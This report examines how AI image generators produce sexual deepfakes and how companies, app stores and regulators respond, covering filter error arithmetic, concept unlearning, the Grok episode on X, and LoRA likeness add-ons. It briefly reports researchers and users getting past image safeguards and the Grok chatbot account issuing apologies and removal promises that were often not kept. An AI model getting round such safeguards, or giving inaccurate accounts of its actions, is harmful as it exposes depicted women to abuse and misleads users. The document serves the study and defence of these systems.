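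Some AI companies are also suppliers. Google makes Gemini and also runs an app store, a search engine, an advertising network, a sign-in service and a payment service. WIRED reported in 2025 that users had gotten Gemini and ChatGPT to alter photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis. Google is unlikely to remove its own chatbot from its store, and if it removed a competitor's for the same fault, the competitor could accuse it of abusing its position.

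Suppliers have put pressure on services with lawful uses. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had privately threatened to remove Grok from its app store. The model-sharing site Civitai lost its card processing in May 2025, even though it had just banned AI models that depict real people. It then turned to cryptocurrency. Civitai is much smaller than the leading AI companies, which may have made it easier for a payment company to drop.

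A supplier's threat would be more believable if it were narrower. An app store could refuse an update until the company disables an image-editing feature, and a payment company could decline to process charges for that feature alone. Lawful users would keep the rest of the service, so the supplier could more easily carry out the threat. But the supplier would need a way to check whether the company had fixed the fault, and app stores missed dozens of dedicated nudification apps until outsiders searched for them.

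The legal grounds for seizing a chatbot company's domain would also be weaker. The affidavit in the June case argued that the site's owners had "invited, encouraged, and permitted" users to publish fakes without consent, citing the site's terms as evidence. A chatbot company that forbids such images has not invited anyone to publish them. Prosecutors would have a better case if the company advertised the ability to undress people, but they would still have to connect the company to the publication of an image.

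Even a successful threat would affect only one company's model. Of the AI model mentions that Medeiros and colleagues found on 4chan, 12.9% were of Grok and 11.7% were of Stable Diffusion, so users were already discussing plenty of alternatives. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion can keep using it without an app store, a web host or a payment processor.

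## Blocking the output inside a hosted generator

Suppliers are unlikely to cut off a general-purpose AI company, so preventing its model from making sexual deepfakes depends mostly on the company's own safeguards. A company that runs the model on its own servers can intervene at several points, from choosing the training data to marking the finished picture.

### Choosing the training data

An image model learns from a huge collection of captioned pictures. Before training, the developer can use detection software to remove certain pictures, such as those that show nudity. The software will miss some and remove some harmless ones. Checking the collection against a database of known CSAM can remove those images, but Ding and Suresh point out that a comparable database of adults' images is harder to build.

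Even a well-filtered model can combine things it learned separately. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, note that Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce sexually explicit images although its developers had left the pictures rated most sexual out of its training data. They tested removing pictures of children, so that a model can't combine them with sexual content learned from pictures of adults. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the children, and the 6% it missed would amount to millions in a collection of billions of pictures.

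Creţu and colleagues then trained models on filtered and unfiltered collections and had people check the output for images of a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for abuse images. The filtered models were still very likely to produce one within 12 attempts, though the children looked at least six years older. Filtering also made it harder to generate a playground, or a young woman when the request said "woman" or "mother". The researchers used an older model design, so the numbers may not hold for current products.

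### Training the model to refuse

Developers can also train a model to refuse requests. In ChatGPT, the chat model reads the conversation first and can decline to start the image generator. The model can miss a harmful request that is innocently worded, or refuse a lawful one that resembles a forbidden one.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) shows what these refusals added to the company's other filters. It reports a test on 364 erotic-content examples collected from human testers who were trying to defeat the safeguards. The filters alone prevented a forbidden image 97.1% of the time and allowed 91.2% of permitted requests. Adding refusals changed those figures to 97.9% and 88.4%, so forbidden images fell by about a quarter and wrongful refusals rose by about a third. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use across all topics, the complete system wrongly refused only 0.7%.

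A model can also learn to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that a "thinking" version trained this way produced forbidden images on 6.7% of hostile prompts, compared with 22.0% for the standard version. After filtering, however, forbidden images got through at almost the same rate in both versions, because the filters caught 96.1% of the standard version's forbidden images and only 87.5% of the thinking version's. The training had probably already eliminated the obvious cases, leaving the filters with harder ones.

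### Screening the request and the photograph

A separate classifier can check a request before the generator runs. It typically scores the request for each kind of forbidden content, and the operator blocks anything above a chosen threshold. OpenAI offers other developers a free classifier that scores 13 categories. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it can check both text and pictures for sexual content, but it checks only text for sexual content involving minors. The published accuracy figures also cover only text, so a small company using the classifier can't tell from them how well it detects sexual pictures.

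The operator can screen uploaded photographs too. In 2025 OpenAI used a classifier that sorted them as showing no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. It detected 97% of the children, but one in five of the pictures it labelled "child" belonged in another category. OpenAI had set the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children because the company did not allow users to edit photographs of children.

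OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a check that considers the words and the photograph together, because checking them separately can miss what a request is trying to do. A holiday snapshot and an instruction to change someone's clothes are each harmless alone, but together they may be an attempt to undress a stranger.

A woman can't reliably protect her photographs herself before someone uploads them. Several research tools add faint noise to a picture, meant to spoil any later AI edit. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, 2026) tested four of these tools against nudification, using 648 synthetic pictures of clothed adults. Protection worked in only one configuration of one tool, and only if the protected area exactly matched the area the other person later chose to alter.

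### Checking the finished picture

The operator can examine a picture after the model makes it and before the customer sees it. For this check, OpenAI uses a model trained to reason about the company's content rules. The check can catch a sexual result that nobody could have predicted from the request, but it uses computing time and can misjudge borderline pictures.

On hostile prompts for the standard version of Images 2.0, OpenAI's check of the request would have caught 77.2% of the forbidden images, and its check of the picture would have caught 87.3%. Together they missed 3.9%, so the second check helped a great deal, though they would have missed slightly fewer, 2.9%, if their mistakes had been unrelated.

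### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a generator receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are abusive and the rest are lawful. A filter that catches 99% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones would stop 9,900 abusive requests, miss 100 and block 99,900 lawful ones. About 91% of the blocked requests would be lawful, even though the filter classifies 99% of requests correctly, because lawful requests far outnumber abusive ones.

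| Abusive requests caught | Lawful requests blocked | Abusive requests let through per day | Lawful requests blocked per day | Share of blocked requests that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 100 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 100 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 10 | 499,500 | 2% |

As with hash matching, a setting that catches more abuse usually also blocks more lawful requests, so the operator may have to choose between settings like those in the last two rows. Moving from the fourth row to the fifth stops 990 more abusive requests a day but blocks nearly 490,000 more lawful ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the operator needs a better classifier or more information, such as the finished picture.

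A second filter can reduce either missed abuse or wrongful blocks. Suppose both filters have the 99% and 1% rates and their mistakes are unrelated. If the operator blocks anything that either filter flags, only one abusive request a day gets through, but wrongful blocks nearly double to about 199,000. If it blocks only what both filters flag, wrongful blocks fall to 999 a day, but 199 abusive requests get through.

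How strict the filter should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Wrongly blocking a swimwear advert wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while a sexual deepfake that gets through can harm a woman for years. That is a good reason to accept many wrongful blocks in this category, although a company that annoys hundreds of thousands of customers a day will be tempted to loosen the filter.

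### Limiting edits of real people

An operator can make screening easier by restricting what anyone may do with pictures of real people. The software then only has to detect a real person and check whether the rules allow the edit, rather than judge whether the edit is abusive.

OpenAI's limits on depicting real people have varied across its products and over time. Its earlier DALL-E models tried to block all images of public figures. In March 2025 the company began allowing pictures of adult public figures, while banning erotic content and letting those figures opt out. Its video generator Sora 2 launched that September with much stricter limits. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users could not upload pictures containing a realistic person, and the service blocked videos of real people unless those people had agreed to the use of their likeness through a feature called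 cameo.

A rule like Sora's also prevents harmless uses such as restoring a family photograph. It can fail if the software does not recognise that a picture shows a real person, and it can block pictures of invented people who look real. OpenAI said Sora's launch restrictions might change.

### Suspending accounts and marking pictures

Someone whose request is blocked can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one forbidden image. Suspending the account after five blocked requests would reduce that to about 5%, if the person couldn't open another account.

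Suspensions can also affect innocent customers. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of lawful requests at random, about one in 300 people who make 100 requests will reach five blocks. In practice, the mistakes would fall mostly on certain customers. A medical illustrator or a swimwear designer could reach the limit in an afternoon, while most customers might never be blocked. A person should therefore probably review an account before the operator closes it.

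OpenAI bans users who upload known CSAM and reports the match to NCMEC. The company said it combined automated checks with human review to find patterns of misuse on Sora, and that it told users about penalties and let them respond.

The last safeguard marks every picture as synthetic without judging its content. Images 2.5 attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, and embeds Google DeepMind's invisible SynthID watermark. Copying or converting the file can remove the metadata, which is one reason to add a watermark. Such marks do little for the person depicted, and Ding and Suresh cite a study in which people considered pornographic deepfakes no less wrong when they were labeled fictional. But an investigator who traces a marked picture to a company may also learn which customer requested it.

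### How well the safeguards perform

OpenAI has published several test results for sexual content:

| System | What the test covered | Forbidden results prevented | Permitted content allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4o image generation, March 2025 | Erotic content, human testers' examples | 97.9% | 88.4% |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Sexual content using a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Images 2.0, as retested for the September 2026 card | Sexual content | 97.9% | Not reported |
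| Images 2.5 Flare, September 2026 | Sexual content | 99.0% | Not reported |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst, September 2026 | Sexual content | 99.5% | Not reported |

The Sora 2 result is the most relevant because it is the only one specifically about real people. OpenAI ran hostile prompts through a version of the model without refusals, graded the videos, and measured how many its filters would block. The Images 2.5 tests grouped all sexual content, including pictures of invented people, and counted "compromising depictions of real people" in a miscellaneous category. Sunburst showed a forbidden image on 1.64% of the prompts in that miscellaneous category.

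The improvement from Images 2.0 to 2.5 is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a test of 193 sexual prompts in which Images 2.0 failed four times, Flare twice and Sunburst once. With one failure in 193, the true failure rate for similar prompts could be almost 3%. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the rate of forbidden images shown.

Sunburst also depended heavily on blocking. It produced an acceptable picture for 77.0% of hostile prompts on all topics but only 10.4% of the sexual ones, and the filters had to stop nearly all the rest. Without the filters, the model's own training would have provided little protection against sexual prompts.

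Outside tests are less reassuring, though they cover different things. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results on 52% of a set of risky prompts and Seedream 4.5 on 40%. Both did especially badly on violent and disturbing images, so these scores are weak evidence of how either model handles sexual deepfakes. In June 2026 the security firm Mindgard got ChatGPT to make sexualised and violent pictures, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. OpenAI then added safeguards, but the researchers said they could still get around them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*.

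A high score also depends on what the company forbids. The bikini edits that users got from ChatGPT and Gemini in 2025 may not count as failures in a test for nudity, even if the women in the photographs would object strongly. The failure of Grok's safeguards also showed that OpenAI's figures may not apply to other companies.

### Why there is nothing to take down

A platform removes a sexual deepfake by deleting a file. A generator's operator can delete any copy saved in a customer's account, but this does not change the model that made the picture. The model produced the deepfake by combining patterns learned from many pictures with the customer's photograph and instructions. The picture was not stored in the model's parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, adjusted during training.

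Models memorise some training pictures almost exactly, but nobody can look up one of those pictures among the parameters and delete it, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains. The paper distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing its outputs, and warns that one does not guarantee the other.

**Deleting training data** means removing particular pictures and training a new model without them, which is extremely expensive for a large system. The new model may still produce similar images. Bogen and colleagues describe an image model that was trained only on openly licensed pictures but could still draw Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character.

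Deleting training data would do even less for most victims of sexual deepfakes. The customer supplies the woman's photograph with the request, so the model may never have been trained on images of her. Deletion is still worthwhile if the data contains abuse images, since the people in them have good reason to object to their use in training, whatever the model later produces.

**Unlearning** usually means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned something. It costs much less than retraining the model from scratch, but Bogen and colleagues point out that most unlearning methods for generative AI only make an unwanted output less likely. Making the model unlearn one woman's face would not solve the problem, for the same reason that deleting her pictures would not. A developer would have to make the model unlearn nudity.

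*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven unlearning methods, which alter a model to remove a concept, on objects and artistic styles. With one method, the unwanted concept appeared in 4.4% of pictures made from ordinary requests, but in 71.2% when the researchers used software to search for inputs that would bring it back. A more thorough method kept the concept to 6.3% under the same search, but the altered model drew unrelated things correctly only 52.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the weaker method.

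Newer methods have reduced this trade-off but not removed it. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a method that suppressed its targets about 97% of the time. The score for how well pictures matched their descriptions fell only from 25.8 to 24.6. A competing method suppressed 100% of its targets, but its score dropped to 14.1. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that tests often check only the concept named for removal. A model that has unlearned "vehicle" may still draw a red car, and one that has unlearned "nudity" might have similar gaps.

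Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, examined the internals of models that had apparently unlearned a concept. They brought nudity back in roughly half to three-quarters of test pictures, depending on the method, by adding signals taken from the original model. Those signals carried information about nudity, so the experiment doesn't prove that the altered models had kept all of that information themselves. People who download a model can make such changes, but customers of a hosted service can't.

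Unlearning is equally hard to verify in chatbots that can search, remember earlier conversations and use other software. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude from a survey of the research that testing only the model cannot show that information is gone from such a system, or that a later update won't restore it.

Suppressing outputs leaves the training data unchanged and tries to stop customers from getting forbidden results. Filters around the model do this without changing its parameters, so an operator can update them within hours of discovering a problem. But a filter usually has to learn from pictures of nudity to recognise it, so the complete system still contains knowledge that the developer may have tried to remove from the generator.

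Suppressing outputs is the most practical remedy for a hosted service, because the harm comes from the picture and the operator can check each one. No company could prove that it had complied with a law requiring its model to "forget" how to make sexual deepfakes. Bogen and colleagues suggest judging whether a developer took reasonable steps, while accepting that some outputs will get through. That standard would need to be specific, or a company could meet it with a weak filter.

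### Compared with platform moderation

A hosted generator's filters can prevent harm that a takedown can only limit. But they have to succeed every time, because the operator can't recall an image once the customer has saved it. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up can still remove it later, although people may already have seen or copied it.

When a hosted generator blocks a request, normally only the customer and the operator know, whereas someone who reports a post to a platform can check that it was removed. A woman whose colleague tried to use the generator to undress her in a photograph doesn't learn of the attempt, which may spare her distress but also denies her a warning. To tell her, the operator would have to identify her from her face.

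XSafeAI describes Nano Banana Pro as quietly changing risky requests to produce safer pictures. This is less confrontational than a refusal, but a customer with a lawful request may not know it was changed and may think that the model draws badly.

**Who can appeal.** The EU's Digital Services Act gives people whose posts are removed a right to complain. A customer whose request is blocked can usually reword it, and losing one picture rarely justifies a formal procedure. If 1% of the 99,900 people wrongly blocked each day in the example complained, the operator would have about 1,000 cases a day to review. Losing an account is more serious, especially for someone who uses it for work, so an appeal like the one OpenAI described for Sora makes more sense there.

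When a generator wrongly allows a sexual deepfake, the person depicted usually can't object until she sees the picture. OpenAI's opt-out lets public figures object in advance, but most victims of sexual deepfakes are not famous enough to use it.

Researchers can test a generator much as Li and colleagues tested X, but they can't see how many abusive requests real customers make or how often the filters block lawful ones. OpenAI publishes results from its own hostile prompts and warns that they do not represent ordinary traffic. Its two 2026 cards report how often forbidden images got through, but they give no separate rate for wrongly blocked requests, as the 2025 documents did.

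Researchers also can't lawfully try to generate CSAM, so outsiders must rely heavily on the companies that sell or run the filters for it. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for detecting new CSAM and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous evaluations. OpenAI has since added a model card for its CSAM image classifier to its *Deployment safety* page.

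An operator could make its safeguards much easier to judge by regularly publishing how many requests it blocked and the error rates that independent reviewers found in a random sample. The sample would have to include requests that the filters allowed, because the figures would otherwise leave out abuse that the operator failed to detect.

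## Grok on X: when the platform is also the generator

A company that generates an image usually doesn't control the site where a customer posts it. Elon Musk's AI company xAI owns both the chatbot Grok and X, so it controlled the generator and the site when users began using Grok to undress people in photographs at the end of 2025. Anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph, mention Grok's account and ask for an altered version, which the account then posted publicly in the same thread.

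Researchers who studied the episode mostly counted "sexualised images", a broader category than sexual deepfakes because it includes people in underwear or swimwear. On X, Grok typically refused to generate nudity but would put the person in a photograph into revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

### How it began

Requests to undress people increased throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. On 28 December, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16. The next day X introduced a photo-editing feature, The Independent reported. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

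In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for The New York Times that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They link the surge to Musk's posts, but the new feature was only two days old and probably contributed too.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and nearly all of those were written by someone other than the original poster. These figures fit what victims described, but they do not show how often people altered strangers' photographs, because many of the mentions were ordinary questions.

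A 23-year-old student woke on New Year's Day to find that a stranger had used Grok to cut her boyfriend out of a photograph and put her in a bikini. A second stranger had then asked Grok to put her in something smaller. She and her friends reported the images and heard nothing, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). When she reported another post by one of the two users, X replied that it had found no violation. The images were still up a week later.

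The images on X often appeared under the victim's own post, which should have made notice and takedown easier, because victims usually struggle to discover that an image exists. Some victims argued with Grok, and its replies often contained apologies and promises to remove the images, but many of the images stayed up. A performance artist told Bloomberg, whose report The Star republished, that neither blocking Grok's account nor posting that she did not consent had worked.

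### How many images

The AI detection company Copyleaks produced the lowest estimate. It found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the part of the stream it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The following week, Genevieve Oh, a researcher who had earlier audited Google searches for deepfakes, analysed the account's output for 24 hours. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced estimates for longer periods.

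| Estimate | Period | Method | Sexualised images | Equivalent over 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Observed part of the image stream | About 1 a minute | 2,880 |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Analysed images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 an hour | 321,600 |
| The New York Times | 31 December–8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and staff checked some of them | At least 1.8 million, women only | 400,000 |
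| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Classified a random sample of 20,000 images | About 3 million men, women and children | 545,000 |

Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, which implies about 7,900 images an hour in total. The New York Times' data average more than 20,000 an hour, so Oh may have captured only part of the output. The Times called its estimate conservative. The CCDH's figure is the highest partly because the CCDH counted everyone and included swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs, the prompts or whether anyone consented. Some people may therefore have asked for pictures of themselves.

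The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Allowing for sampling error alone, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as CSAM. That may be too broad, because a picture of a child in swimwear could meet the CCDH's definition without meeting a legal definition of CSAM.

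Even the lower figures are very large by the standards of earlier sites. Oh found that the five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour. MrDeepFakes had about 43,000 videos in late 2023. At the rate Oh found, Grok's account would have produced more images than that in under seven hours, although most of them were far less explicit than the videos.

### The 48-hour limit at this scale

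The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect on 19 May 2026, four months too late for these images. Even if it had applied in January and covered all of them, Grok would have generated 321,600 images, at 6,700 an hour, before the first 48-hour limit expired.

If every person reported her image immediately and X took the full 48 hours to delete it, the total online would level off at about 321,600, because X would then be deleting 6,700 images an hour while Grok added another 6,700. The total would stay at that level for as long as the requests continued. If people took an average of three days to find and report an image, the total would rise to 804,000.

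A moderator who spent two minutes on each report could handle 30 an hour. At that rate, X would also need about 223 moderators working at any moment, or 670 a day in eight-hour shifts.

Cutting the 48-hour limit to 4.8 hours would reduce the number of images online to about 32,000. A safeguard that blocked 90% of the images would do the same without changing the limit. But only the safeguard would reduce the number Grok produces, from 160,800 a day to 16,080, so most of the women would have nothing to find or report.

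The real Act would have helped less than this example suggests, because its definition of an intimate image may not cover pictures of women in bikinis. X had already connected to StopNCII, according to AI Forensics' summary of X's 2025 risk report, but hash matching could not catch images that Grok had just made.

### What xAI changed

On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users kept requesting images at the same rate, the limit would have cut output by nearly four-fifths. AI Forensics objected that X was making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

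On 14 January the company announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. The block also covered subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). It applied worldwide to edited pictures, but X blocked newly generated pictures of people in such clothing only where they were illegal.

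These measures had a substantial effect on X. Around half of the images in AI Forensics' first sample showed people in minimal clothing, but the share had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. A subscription requirement reduces the number of images but would not obviously change what they show, so xAI had probably begun tightening Grok's safeguards before it announced the block. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

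The January restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, which could still make sexualised images of individuals on 20 January. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians. Those conversations may not represent ordinary use, but they show that the app and website could produce much more explicit material than the Grok account on X.

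Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February. The chatbot produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) and, in a second round, for 29 of 43 (67%), a drop that could be chance in a test this small. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused comparable requests, according to Particle.news' summary, *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*.

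In some of the tests, the reporters told Grok that the person in the photograph did not consent. An operator can usually argue that it cannot tell from a request whether the person consented, but that defence was not available here because the reporters had stated the lack of consent in the request.

In June, WIRED still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website. The company later removed them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The US removal duty would arguably apply to these pictures as it would to a public gallery, since outsiders could find them.

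### xAI's account

Musk held from the start that people who used Grok to make illegal content should face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X said it removed illegal material, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*. In July 2026 xAI began suing users who, it alleges, evaded Grok's technical blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent.

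Holding these users responsible is reasonable because they chose the victim and asked for the image. A lawsuit might also deter others, especially if the company knows who its paying customers are. But AI Forensics found that plain requests worked in December, so users had not needed to evade anything. Punishment also comes only after someone has made the image, and X had trouble responding even to ordinary reports.

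The company has said less about why its safeguards failed. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an early January post on Grok's account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Since a chatbot runs that account, the post is weak evidence of what xAI's staff had found. Vergnolle cites internal documents reported by The Washington Post that suggest Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

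By October, xAI was telling a US appeals court, in its challenge to a Minnesota law, that its image tool had "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The sharp fall on X shows that xAI could improve its safeguards when it chose to. Reuters' tests contradict the claim for February, but they are too old to show whether it was true in October.

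### The official investigations

On 14 October 2026, Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X to the company's duties on illegal content, including its handling of reports and complaints. Ofcom had identified that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, but said this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case without making findings.

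According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator was still gathering evidence and had not decided whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law. If it finds such grounds, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before reaching a decision. Ofcom had contacted X on 5 January and opened the case a week later. Nine months had passed without a provisional notice, and Ofcom promised another update by the end of the year. It had also tested X and Grok from its own accounts and devices, in an audit that Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates to February and March.

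Ofcom cannot investigate illegal images that people make in the standalone Grok service. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act mainly covers search results and material that users share with one another. The Act generally does not cover a picture that a chatbot generates for one person without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the service has to check the user's age. If someone made the same deepfake through Grok's account on X and in Grok's app, Ofcom could ask what X had done to prevent it but could do little about the copy made in the app.

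The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and opened an investigation on 26 January. It had not announced an outcome by 3 December, the week a separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports, and that in one it had classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of the platform or closely connected to it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could leave its own generator out of its risk assessment.

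| Body | Service it dealt with | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | X, including Grok's account | Investigation open, no provisional notice by 14 October |
| European Commission | X and its use of Grok | Investigation open on 3 December |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | X and xAI | Opened a data protection investigation on 3 February |
| California attorney general | xAI and Grok | Opened an investigation on 14 January |
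| Malaysia and Indonesia | Grok | Temporary blocks from the weekend of 10–11 January |
| Apple | The X and Grok apps | Accepted a revised Grok app after rejecting an earlier one |

The Information Commissioner's case may reach further than Ofcom's, because data protection law can apply even if an image never appeared on a platform. The case covers how X and xAI used people's personal data when they developed and ran Grok, and whether they had safeguards against harmful altered images.

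French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, before any of these bodies acted. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that the tool was still running in the United States with limited government intervention.

### Apple's threat

Three US senators wrote to Apple and Google on 9 January asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores. They argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claims to offer safer apps (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Apple removed neither, but it was already privately pressuring xAI that month.

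Apple reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app. After xAI made further changes, Apple accepted another version. These details come from a letter to the senators, obtained by NBC News and quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

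Apple could pressure xAI by holding back an update, without cutting off existing users. But outsiders did not learn of the dispute until April, so they could not check at the time whether xAI had made the fixes Apple asked for. Apple also had no control over Grok's website, where WIRED found the deepfakes in June.

### What caused the changes

Takedown rules explain very little of xAI's response, because none of the changes to Grok itself followed from a duty to remove a reported image. X deleted some images, but Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reported that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that some pictures could still be reached by direct link after X removed the posts.

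Platform-safety duties probably mattered more. X limited the feature to subscribers on the day of the Commission's order, and blocked the edits two days after Ofcom opened its case. The company restricted the Grok account on X, which both regulators could investigate, but left the Grok app and website largely unrestricted. AI Forensics calls this regulatory arbitrage, which means keeping a harmful feature in the part of a business that the law does not reach.

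Publicity could have produced the same pattern, however, because the images on X were the ones everybody could see. Malaysia and Indonesia also blocked Grok between X's two announcements, and the press covered the story throughout, so the timing doesn't show which of these pressures had an effect. If the regulators did influence xAI, they did so without a ruling, since neither Ofcom's nor the Commission's investigation of Grok had yet led to a finding or a fine.

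Attention sometimes helped the company. X's head of product reported on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the platform's history, though he did not mention the images. A company that gains traffic from a controversy has a commercial reason to delay acting on it.

Apple's intervention is the one most clearly linked to a particular change, because xAI altered the app after Apple rejected it. Apple used its store rules to act against a service that Ofcom had no power to investigate for making illegal images. But those rules applied only to the app, and only as long as Apple chose to enforce them.

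Some of this pressure was possible because X and Grok have the same owner, so a regulator could question the platform about the generator. That connection is missing when people make an image in Grok's app and share it outside X. Ding and colleagues note that people have used Telegram group chats to help one another make sexual deepfakes with Grok. Ofcom's case against X does not cover an image that stays in such a chat.

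## Open-weight models and the sites that share them

xAI could change what Grok produced within days because the company ran the model on its own servers. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such control. Once people have downloaded the parameters, they can run the model, alter it and pass it on without contacting the publisher again. Takedown rules can still reach the websites where people find these models, chiefly Civitai and Hugging Face, and the small files that adapt a model to draw one particular woman.

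### How a likeness add-on works

Most of an image model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers. Adjusting all of them to train the model on a new face takes a lot of memory and computing power. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead leaves the original numbers unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them.

The correction needs far fewer numbers than the original grid because it is built from two thin grids. If one of the model's grids has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds 9 million numbers. The correction must have the same shape, but it can be the product of a 3,000-by-16 grid and a 16-by-3,000 grid. Together, those hold 96,000 numbers, about 1% of the original. The adapted grid is W + BA, where W is the frozen original and B and A are the thin grids.

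During training, software adds random noise to captioned photographs of the person, and the model tries to remove it. After each attempt, the software adjusts only B and A to reduce the error. Eventually the model draws the person's face whenever their name or a code word appears in a request. The photographs can be ordinary because the add-on supplies only the likeness. The base model, the general-purpose model it attaches to, supplies everything else, including nudity if its training data contained any.

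A file that adapts a base model to depict one person has a lot in common with a picture. Somebody uploaded it to a web page, and it usually carries the name of the person it depicts. She can send the site a link and say that she never agreed to it, and the site can delete the file without affecting anyone who uses the base model for something else.

A moderator can't check an add-on by looking at it, because it is only numbers until someone runs it with a base model, so they have to rely on its name, description and sample pictures. Those are usually enough to identify a film star, but 404 Media noted that the likenesses of private people are harder to detect. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes examining a model's parameters and internal behaviour for signs of its training data, without generating any images. Researchers have yet to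 test the combined method in controlled experiments.

### Counting the add-ons

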